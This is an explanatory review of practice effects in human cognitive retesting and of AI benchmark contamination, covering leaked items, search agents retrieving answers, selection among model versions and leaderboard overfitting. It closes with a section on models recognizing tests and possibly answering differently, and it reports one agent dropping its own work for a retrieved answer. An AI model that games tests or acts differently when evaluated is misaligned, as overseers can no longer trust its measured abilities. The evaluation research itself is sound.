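Four meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found average gains of 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations between the first and second test. They cover many kinds of mental test, including tests of reasoning and memory. In *Scoring Higher the Second Time Around* (2012), Calamia, Markon and Tranel examined tests that clinical neuropsychologists often use and found average gains of 0.16 to 0.34 standard deviations, depending on the ability tested.

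Gains in this range would have been hard to detect in the divers. Their error scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2 at the first testing, so a gain of 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations would have been only 0.3 to 0.5 errors. After twelve years, they had improved by 0.3 errors.

Practice helps people less after the first few tests. Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, combined 174 samples from 122 studies in which people took a test up to four times, and found that average scores levelled off after the third test. *Practice Effects on Story Memory and List Learning Tests*, a study of older adults, cites research in which practice mattered most at the first two retests. This may be why the Baltimore volunteers, who had all taken the test before, did no better on the second of two forms taken in one sitting.

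Researchers can make use of this levelling off by giving people one or two practice forms before the first test that counts. By then, people will have learned most of what they can about the procedure, and new forms can prevent them from benefiting from items they have already seen. But each practice session uses up a form, and the Benton test has only three.

The meta-analyses also found that the gain depends on the time between tests, people's age and whether they get a new form. An average from one group can therefore be a poor guide to another. A healthy adult should gain more than the average when repeating a form after a week, and less when taking a new form after several years.

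### People with good memories may gain more

*Practice effect and test-retest reliability of the Mini-Mental State Examination-2* reports results from 60 people with dementia who took the same form of a widely used short test of mental function twice. Their average score on the standard version rose from 13.70 to 14.42, a gain of only about 0.13 standard deviations. When asked to recall three words, they remembered an average of 0.33 both times. People who forget the words within minutes are unlikely to benefit from having heard them at an earlier session.

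People with memory problems can still show practice effects, as Benedict's patients with multiple sclerosis did, so a correction for practice has to suit the person. Pucci and colleagues provide cut-offs that predict a person's second score from the first and allow for practice, with separate figures for repeating Version A and switching to Version B. Those figures come from healthy people, so they could make someone with dementia seem to have got worse when nothing had changed.

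Unequal gains can also mislead researchers who study ageing. Salthouse and Tucker-Drob (2008), in *Implications of short term retest effects for longitudinal change*, give the example of a study in which the scores of more educated people fall less over time. This could happen because educated people gain more from having taken the test before, even if their abilities decline just as fast as other people's. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that education protects the ageing brain. They write that researchers often ignore retest gains because they assume the gains are small or soon disappear, although gains can average 0.40 standard deviations or more.

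Some researchers treat the practice effect as useful information. *Practice Effects on Story Memory and List Learning Tests* cites studies suggesting that a person who fails to improve on a repeated test may be in the early stages of dementia. It also cites contrary results, in which people who later developed memory problems improved at the second testing and then declined sharply. If failure to improve proves to be a dependable sign, a clinician who always switches forms will miss it, because a new form removes most of the gain a healthy person would show.

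### Does switching forms make scores less reliable?

Benedict's experiment also addressed a common and reasonable worry, that a new form might reduce the correlation between a person's first and second scores. Suppose one design on Form C reminds a patient of a house, which makes it easy to remember. If the patient repeats Form C, the same association will probably help again and make the two scores more alike, but it will not help on Form D. Part of the consistency on a repeated form therefore comes from how well its particular items suit each person, which is weak evidence about their memory in general.

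Benedict found that the correlations were at least as high with new forms as with repeated ones. This was because many patients who repeated a form scored close to the maximum the second time. For example, four patients might score 5, 7, 9 and 11 out of 12 at first, and then 11, 12, 12 and 12 on the same form a week later. The second set of scores hardly separates the patients, which lowers the correlation. Patients given new items scored further from the maximum, so their scores could still show how they differed.

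*The robust reliability of neuropsychological measures*, a broader meta-analysis of common neuropsychological tests, supports Benedict's finding. It reports that most retest correlations were 0.7 or higher and that using alternate forms made little difference. Some memory tests fell below 0.7, and the possible reasons it lists include practice effects and scores too close to the maximum.

The Auto-GEMS results point the other way. First and second total scores correlated 0.88 for people who repeated Version A, but only about 0.55 for people who switched to Version B. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the two figures come from different groups, which may not have been equally varied. One task suggests that this mattered. On this task, people click on numbers and letters in alternating order as fast as they can, so they have little to remember from one month to the next. Yet the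 correlation was 0.76 for those who repeated Version A and 0.10 for those who switched, a larger gap than new items seem likely to explain.

If the Auto-GEMS figures did reflect only the change of form, Pucci and colleagues' test would detect change in one healthy person better when that person repeated the same version. The standard error of a difference would be 0.49 standard deviations with Version A twice and 0.95 with a switch to Version B. The practice gain from repeating Version A was only about 0.19 standard deviations, and an examiner could subtract it. Benedict's experiment clearly favors new forms, because repeating the same ones often produced large gains, while switching did not reduce the correlations.

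## How do test items reach an AI model, and what does leakage do to its scores?

An AI model normally learns nothing from taking a test, but any text that contains the items can raise its score. In experiments, small models went from answering about half the items correctly to nearly all of them after training on them many times. For large commercial models on public tests, estimates of the gain range from almost nothing to about 14 percentage points.

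### Testing the same model twice

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one, partly at random. If a frozen model takes the same form twice and saves nothing in between, any difference between its scores is sampling noise, which comes from those random picks.

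An evaluator can measure this noise by repeating the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes 64 runs of the model o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. The model did not succeed consistently on 138 of them. Suppose it always solved the other 362 and had an even chance on each of the 138, which would make the noise as large as possible. The number of tasks solved would then have a standard deviation of √(138 × 0.25), or about 5.9 tasks (1.2 percentage points). A second run would be as likely to score below the first as above it.

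Nobody can observe a person's true score, but an evaluator can come close to measuring a frozen model's by running the test many times. That true score still applies only to the form used. If the answers to that form have leaked, 64 runs will give a very precise estimate of an inflated score.

### How items reach a model

Developers gather much of their training text from the public web, which contains many benchmarks and pages that quote them. Benchmarks built from existing material are especially prone to leakage. The tasks in SWE-bench come from public software projects, so the solutions were online before the benchmark existed. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six benchmarks of this kind and found more than 85 per cent of their source projects in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. For more than half of the tasks, later versions of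 the projects' code still contained the fix.

Developers try to filter such material out. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a scan of all the training data for overlap with 208 benchmarks. In the worst-affected dataset, 0.026 per cent of the documents matched. Even a smaller share could raise scores. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, calculated that 10,000 benchmark questions, inserted once, would make up only about 0.003 per cent of the training text of a model with 774 million weights. They estimated that this single exposure could raise the model's accuracy on those questions by as much as three percentage points.

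Testing a model can itself leak unpublished items. Many models run only on their developers' computers, so an evaluator has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep them and train a later model on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, faced this problem with GSM1k, a set of new, unpublished arithmetic problems. They believed that developers do not usually train on such queries, but as a precaution they withheld a few finished problems from the test. If a later model did better on the problems they had sent than on the withheld ones, a leak would be a likely explanation.

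Test items can also reach a model in different words. Someone may translate a question or rewrite it for a worksheet, or a developer may use one model to generate training problems for another, some of which closely follow a benchmark. The scan in *K2-Horizon* cannot find paraphrases or translations. It is less clear whether they help a model, and the results of two studies from 2026 seem to conflict.

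Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on up to ten copies scored close to those trained on none, while models trained on about 100 scored close to the maximum. But the models solved almost none of the problems when the wording or numbers were changed, regardless of how many copies they had trained on. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, gave existing models extra training on items that matched benchmark questions in content but not in wording. Scores also rose on other questions from the same benchmark, by about as much as after training on exact copies, or more. Training on items that only shared similar topics did not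 have this effect.

The results probably differ because the models in the two studies differed in ability. The largest model that Schaeffer and colleagues trained had 344 million weights and could solve hardly any competition problems without leakage. A model that weak can reproduce a string of text but cannot adapt a solution to a reworded problem. The models in the other study could. For models in actual use, an evaluator should therefore assume that a paraphrase of a leaked item has leaked too.

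### Finding the answers during the test

A search agent is a model that can search the web and work in several steps. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents made by Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions. For about 3.4 per cent of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark, with answers, from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In some cases an agent discarded its own calculation and used the answer it had found.

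These questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues repeated them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on the affected questions in their three benchmarks fell by about 15 per cent. Since so few questions were affected, this would change the total score on Humanity's Last Exam by about half a point at most. Even with Hugging Face blocked, the same answers may appear in papers, blogs and other copies.

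The problem can be much larger with older tests. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied six sets of medical questions, mainly with an agent called Tongyi Deep Research. The agent retrieved the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which draws on medical entrance exams, but for about 1 per cent of those in MedXpertQA, a newer and harder set. Exam questions spread through revision websites and forums, and the older sets have had more time to spread.

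Web search raised the agent's score on MedMCQA from 72 to 87 per cent, but most of that gain did not come from leaked answers. The agent got about 95 per cent of questions right when it had retrieved the answer, and 84 per cent when it had found likely sources of the benchmark but neither the question nor the answer. If the questions with leaked answers were otherwise no easier than the rest, leakage added about 11 points on a quarter of the test, or two to three points overall. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' estimate that leakage during search raised scores by up to 4 per cent.

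An agent can also carry items from one session to the next if the software around it saves notes, files or past conversations. It might store a worked solution in March and open the file in June. This route is the most like human practice, because the agent benefits from its own earlier attempt. The evaluator can prevent this by starting each test with an empty memory, which no examiner can do with a patient. But if the memory is part of the product, an agent without it is a somewhat different product. In that case, the evaluator could use Benedict's design from the last section, giving some copies of the agent the old form again and others a new one, and comparing their gains.

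### GSM1k, an early test with new items

GSM1k is a useful example because its makers did much of what a maker of alternate forms should do. The original benchmark, GSM8K, has about 8,500 school arithmetic problems and was published by OpenAI in 2021. By 2024 leading models were solving over 95 per cent of its test questions, and many researchers suspected that leakage was partly responsible.

Zhang and colleagues had people write 2,108 new problems in the same style, without help from AI. Reviewers checked the problems, and other people solved them without seeing the intended answers. The researchers then chose 1,205 that matched the originals in the size of their answers. To test whether the two sets looked alike, they asked people to pick out the one new problem from a group of five. People succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In another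 check, 14 people solved an average of 4.36 new problems in fifteen minutes and 4.07 old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

They also tried both sets on two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K. These served as reference models, which are frozen models known not to have been exposed to any form. Evaluators can use such models to measure how hard each form is. Each model scored about the same on both sets, but both models were weak at arithmetic, so their results provide little evidence about the harder problems.

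The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Several families of models, including Phi and Mistral, scored lower on the new problems at almost every size. A model with an inflated score could still be fairly capable. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

The strongest models did about equally well on both sets. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that leaked answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues favoured the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap between the two sets, and its developer is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. If they are right, a leaked item inflates a model's score only when the model could not have solved it otherwise. Leakage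 that barely changes scores on an easy test could therefore raise them considerably on a harder one.

Leakage did not explain the whole gap either. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, as one would expect if they had trained on it, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large gap assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it using synthetic data, which may have contained the reasoning behind the answers but not the questions. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or used GSM8K scores to choose between versions of a model.

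### Coding benchmarks in doubt

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which had been a standard measure of programming ability. Each task gives a model a description of a real bug in a public software project and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests check the model's fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, from three different developers, could each reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes word for word.

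Some of these details helped models pass tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, a Django task, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly call for. The model wrote in its reasoning that the setting was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" of Django. A programmer who had never read about that version would have had little chance of choosing the same name.

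None of this shows how much leakage raised the total score. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by disguising the tasks. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, but left the fault and the tests unchanged.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Drop in percentage points |
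|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The drop for Gemini may be larger partly because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other three models, rewording the description made little or no difference, while new names alone lowered their scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions to reach a fix that it had found in 37 under the original names.

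The disguise could have made tasks harder even if they had not leaked. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 19 of them (17.27 per cent) with or without the disguise. If its successes had fallen by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, and chance could hide a difference that small. Renaming also removes the benefit of general familiarity with a project, which is a legitimate advantage for a programmer. The drops in the table are therefore better read as an upper estimate of what the models gained from leaked items.

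Wu and colleagues instead removed the tasks that had probably leaked. On tasks of medium difficulty, the success rates of the ten best entries on two public leaderboards fell by more than a fifth. The relative fall shrank from 40 per cent for entries from 2023 to 5 per cent for those from 2025. Wu and colleagues attribute this to newer models being better at solving unfamiliar problems, which fits the GSM1k results. But the removed tasks may also have been easier than the rest, and removing easier tasks would also lower stronger models' scores less.

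Other developers have kept the benchmark but dropped suspect items. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened three SWE-bench sets for signs of memorization and excluded the flagged problems from its headline figures. Excluding items removes some leaked ones but also changes the test form, so new scores may not be comparable with older ones.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding much less leakage in it. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. Some had tests that rejected correct solutions, and others had tests that accepted incomplete ones. These faults make it hard to interpret the rise in the best score from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent over eight months.

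### Detecting leakage

A developer can search the training data for test items, although a search for matching text misses paraphrases. Outsiders usually have to infer leakage from the model's behavior. The simplest way is to compare its scores on old and new items, as Zhang and colleagues did. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) cites an early example in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none out of ten recent ones.

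The comparison fails if the new items are harder, just as a patient who moves from Form C to Form D of the Benton test may seem to get worse. A drop in scores can also reflect a model's knowledge of the older material rather than leakage. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) compares an older set of web-search questions, BrowseComp, with 335 new ones that depend on facts less than 90 days old. Agents scored about 25 to 40 points lower on the new questions, although people needed similar effort for both sets. Without web access, one model answered 44.5 per cent of the old questions within four attempts, while every model answered less than 2 per cent of the new ones. Some of the old questions may have leaked, but a model can also answer old questions from general knowledge, and the gap of 25 to 40 points includes both effects.

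Another method is to give the model part of an item and see whether it can supply the rest. Near-perfect recall of a long, unusual passage is strong evidence of leakage, but failure to recall it is only weak evidence that the item did not leak. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) notes that developers of closed models may build in safeguards against reproducing training text, which would hide memorized items.

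Comparing a model's solution with the official one is even less conclusive. Wu and colleagues point out that a model may work out the same repair from the description alone, or use a memorized idea but write it differently. *SWE Atlas* reports that models' solutions to its coding tasks were not close enough to the originals to suggest copying, but acknowledges that this does not rule out memorization.

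Wu and colleagues therefore look for traces of the whole project. They choose snippets of code that recur within the project but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context. They then give the model the beginning of each snippet and count how often it supplies the missing word. Suppose a model that had never trained on the project would succeed one time in ten. If the model being tested succeeds on 6 of 20 snippets, the project was probably in its training data, because an untrained model would do at least that well with a probability of only about 0.011. A second step checks whether the project's code still contained the fix when the model's developer stopped collecting data. On three models with known training data, the method wrongly flagged fewer than one in ten clean tasks. It can show that a model probably trained on a fix, but not that the model needed the fix to solve the task.

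Evaluators can avoid some of these difficulties by using only items written after the training cutoff, the date when a developer stopped collecting training data. But this date is not always reliable. *LiveBrowseComp* warns that later rounds of training can add well-known events to a model within days, so it leaves those events out. A recent item may also be a reworked version of an old one, and an agent with web access can look up anything already online. A set that is safe for this year's model may be in the training data of next year's.

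### Leakage compared with human practice

When a patient remembers a design from Form C, the memory affects only that patient's next score. A leaked item affects every copy of a model, because all the copies have the same weights. It may also affect later models, since their developers are likely to collect the same web pages. Models from other companies may be affected too if they were trained on the same sources. Giving each copy a different form would not help if all the forms had leaked.

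A model can gain from leaked items before anyone tests it, so its first score may already be inflated. A patient's first score is normally a clean starting point, because people can usually gain from item-specific practice only after they have taken the test. Leakage can also distort comparisons between versions of a model in either direction. If the items leaked between two versions, the newer one will seem to have improved more than it has. If they leaked before the older version was trained and the developer then filtered them out of the newer version's training data, a real improvement may not show at all.

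Unlike a person, a frozen model does not forget test items over time, so a leaked item will help it as much in five years as it does today. A model forgets only during further training, when new text changes its weights. Bordt and colleagues measured this forgetting by inserting questions from seven benchmarks into the training text of small models and comparing accuracy on those questions with accuracy on others they had left out. They counted training in units of 20 tokens per weight, a rule of thumb from the Chinchilla model. Repeating a question 144 times gave a large gain in accuracy at first, but no difference remained after five more units of training on fresh text.

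A larger model, OLMo-7B, which has about seven billion weights, showed a similar pattern. Four repetitions of the test questions raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. After 13 per cent of the remaining training, 87 per cent of that gain had disappeared, leaving about two points. Part of the reason is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. If each step shrinks them by 0.003 per cent, only about 5 per cent of an early change is left after 100,000 steps. The models forgot faster than this because learning from new text also overwrites old changes.

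*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that models forget, but the effect of 144 repetitions was still statistically significant after five units of further training. Bordt and colleagues also found that models remembered questions best when the repetitions were spread evenly through training, and that forgetting stalled when the later text kept repeating the same material. Popular benchmarks are likely to recur in this scattered way, on many websites, which may be why models trained on enormous amounts of text could still recite fixes from SWE-bench.

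The possible gain is also large. Bordt and colleagues give these accuracies for models trained on the amount of text that the Chinchilla rule recommends:

| Weights in the model | Questions not in the training text | Repeated 4 times | Repeated 12 times | Repeated 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
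| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

Four repetitions added about 6 points to the smallest model's score and nearly 16 to the largest model's, much as a healthy person probably gains more from repeating a Benton form than a person with dementia does. People can also come close to a perfect score on a repeated form, as many of Benedict's patients did, but they do so by remembering a short list or a few figures, while a model can do it with thousands of questions. A strong model gains nothing, however, from a leaked item that it would have solved anyway.

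An evaluator therefore cannot correct for leakage by subtracting the same number of points from every model's score. A ranking of models may still be roughly right, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cites evidence that inflated scores do not always change the order of a leaderboard. But to measure how much one model has improved on the last, an evaluator needs to know how much each gained from leaked items, and can rarely work that out from the scores alone.

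## Can a model gain from preparation without seeing the items?

A model can score higher on a test even if no items have leaked. Its developer can train it on tasks of the same kind, or test many versions and release the one with the best score. A model may also recognize that it is taking a test and answer differently than it would in ordinary use. New forms do little to prevent most of this because they have the same format as the old ones. In one study of 56 models, differences in preparation seem to account for almost all of a 19-point gap between newer and older models in school arithmetic.

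### Training on the kind of task a benchmark sets

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls the most direct kind of preparation "training on the test task". This kind most closely resembles people practising for a specific test. For example, a developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data, none of them from the benchmark, or try several mixtures of training text and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores.

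Searching the training data for copied items will not detect gains from practising the same skill on different problems. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check for copies and close paraphrases that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. A training task that practises the same skill on a different problem would pass such a check. The developers presumably want it to pass, since the training is meant to teach the skill.

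Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. They used two benchmarks: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K, the arithmetic problems from the last section. They compared models from before and after November 2023, because around then developers' reports began to mention practices that could amount to training on the test task. Models that take more computation to train usually score higher, so the researchers allowed for that with a formula:

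accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

C is the amount of computation used in training, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point where models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same amount of computation. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same preparation. Each model trained on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before taking MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before taking GSM8K. The older models gained much more from this than the newer ones, and the gap between them closed. As a check, the researchers recreated the gap by preparing copies of older models in this way and comparing them with the unprepared originals.

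| Comparison | Gap at first (percentage points) | Gap after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Prepared and unprepared older models, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Prepared and unprepared older models, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

Leaked items could also have produced the first two gaps, but another experiment makes that unlikely for MMLU. Evaluators often score two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, by checking which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Scored that way, newer models had almost no advantage (0.1 and 1.2 points). When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the advantage grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points on the same questions. On MMLU, the gap almost disappeared without the multiple-choice format. The newer models were better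 at multiple-choice tests, but there is little sign that they knew more.

The GSM8K results are harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model mathematics as well as a format. The newer models may have been better at arithmetic because their developers had trained them on more of it, and the older ones may have caught up by learning the same thing. Equal preparation would close the gap whether it came from skill at arithmetic or familiarity with the format. The method therefore identifies the model that would do best after equal preparation, but someone who plans to use a model without further training may care more about the unadjusted score.

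The results compare models at equal computation, and developers have used far more computation since 2023, so the results also do not mean that AI stopped improving that year. Repeating the experiment with current commercial models would be difficult because evaluators can prepare a model only if they can train it.

The remedy resembles giving people practice forms before the first test that counts. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Afterwards, the organizers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

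### Choosing the best of many versions

A developer usually finishes with several versions of a model and has to pick one. If the developer picks by test score, the winner's score will be too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good.

Suppose each version would get 70 per cent right over a very large number of items. On a form with 500 items, chance moves a version's score up or down by a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points. If chance affects each version independently, the average best score among k versions is

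70 + 2.05 × e(k)

where e(k) is the average highest value among k random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Versions tested | e(k) | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.2% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 74.1% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 74.6% |

In practice the versions would tend to fail on the same items, so luck would raise the best score by less. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the gain would be multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), and the best of ten would average 72.2 per cent.

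A new form removes this kind of luck if the developer has already chosen a version and tests only that one. That version will then score 70 per cent on average. If the developer tries all ten versions on the new form and publishes the best result, the inflation returns even if the items are secret, because it depends only on chance and the number of attempts.

The same thing happens when many developers compete for first place. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that luck raised the top score by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. The researchers drew many small random samples of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. They then scaled this difference down to reflect the full number of tasks.

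Xu and colleagues' correction lowers the two leading models' scores on SWE-bench Verified from 79.2 to 78.3 per cent. This matters because seven of the 13 increases in the top score there in 2025 were smaller than the estimated effect of luck. They also checked their method by ranking models on half the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Averaged over the benchmarks, the top score was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. Using more tasks also reduces the inflation, but halving it takes about four times as many.

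### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on two million of these contests and found that some developers privately tested many versions before publishing a score for one. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. The study found none from academic laboratories. According to the paper's conference version, the developer with 27 versions made one public, and it ranked second.

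Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they used its models to try the practice. They entered two identical copies of one model under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who is allowed to publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. If the margins, about 21 points either way, are 95 per cent intervals, the standard error is about 11 points. The formula above then gives an average gain of 6 points for the better of two identical copies and 22 for the best of 27. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions with 3,000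 votes. The estimates differ mainly because more votes mean less noise.

Singh and colleagues also reported a simulation with much larger gains. They describe it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and the result does depend almost entirely on that choice. A gain of 10 to 20 points from luck seems more realistic for a developer with dozens of equally good versions. On Arena's scale, a 20-point lead over another model means winning about 53 per cent of the votes between them, excluding ties. Even this slight advantage can be enough to pass several competitors.

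Arena also argued that helping developers find their best version is good. It had earlier replied that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that this reply did not address the main point, which was that a developer could use the scores to choose which model to release.

In May 2025 LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, began to label a released model's score provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) extends the label to any model that collected its votes before release. The new votes work like a second form that only the chosen version takes, so they gradually remove the luck from its score. Developers may still test several versions and see the results privately.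 Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit how many versions a developer could test, for instance to three at a time.

### What a score gives away about hidden items

Scores can become even more inflated if a developer uses each result to decide what to try next. Suppose a hidden test has 500 yes-or-no questions, and a programmer with no knowledge of the subject submits random answers. If a set scores below 50 per cent, the programmer reverses every answer in it, so a score of 48 per cent becomes 52. After about 100 submissions, the programmer takes the majority answer to each question. That final set will score about 64 per cent on average, although the same method would score 50 per cent on new questions. The programmer achieves this gain using only the scores, without seeing the correct answer to any item.

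A developer who submits a whole model cannot reverse its answers like this, but can keep the changes that raise the score and undo those that lower it. Some of the changes kept will help only on these items.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that an evaluator can limit the error caused by reusing a test by revealing less about the results. One of their methods answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model's accuracy is at least 80 per cent. Ten answers can form at most 1,024 different sequences, so a developer following a fixed plan could arrive at no more than 1,024 models. For a model chosen in advance, the chance that its score on 500 items is wrong by more than 10 percentage points is less than 1 in 10,000. Even if each sequence leads to a different model, the chance of such an error in the final model's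 score is at most about 9 per cent. Ten exact scores out of 500 would allow about 10²⁷ sequences, too many for the same argument to guarantee anything.

Their other method, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the hidden set with its score on a training set that the developer can use freely. The developer learns only that the scores agree if they are close, and otherwise receives the hidden-set score with random noise added. Because learning that the scores agree tells the developer very little about the hidden set, the evaluator can allow an enormous number of tests as long as the developer does not overfit too often.

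*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler rule for public competitions. The organizer releases a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the participant sees the old score. With a margin of 5 points, the programmer with the random answers would rarely see a score other than the first, so could not tell which sets of answers were slightly better than chance.

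On an ordinary leaderboard, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, k. Under the Ladder, it grows at most with the cube root of log k, which hardly increases. When Blum and Hardt tested both systems against an attack, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. The two systems ranked real entries from a competition with little overfitting almost identically.

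However, the mathematical guarantee is weak for a small test. With 500 items, a margin of 5 points and 100 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula allows an error of roughly 50 percentage points, which offers no protection. With 50,000 items, it allows about 10. These are worst cases and the rule should usually do much better, but a short test has to rely on the rule doing better than its guarantee. A participant can also collect more feedback by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts. A wide margin hides real progress as well as noise. A margin of 2 points would have hidden at least half of the record-breaking increases on SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

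Limiting feedback keeps a model's score on hidden items close to what it would get on new items of the same kind. It doesn't remove the gain from training on the test task, because a model that has practised multiple-choice questions will do better on both the hidden and the new items.

### When a model recognizes a test

Test requests tend to be tidy and self-contained, with an obvious way to mark the answer, while people at work often send half-finished files and change their minds. A model can learn to recognize these differences in training. If it has also learned to respond differently to test-like requests, its test results will be a poor guide to how it behaves in use.

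Current models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models studied, internal activity differed between test requests and real ones.

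Part of this ability is only sensitivity to format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of 37 open models did better than chance at recognizing tests. But when the format of a request no longer indicated whether it was a test, the best models did worse and some fell to chance.

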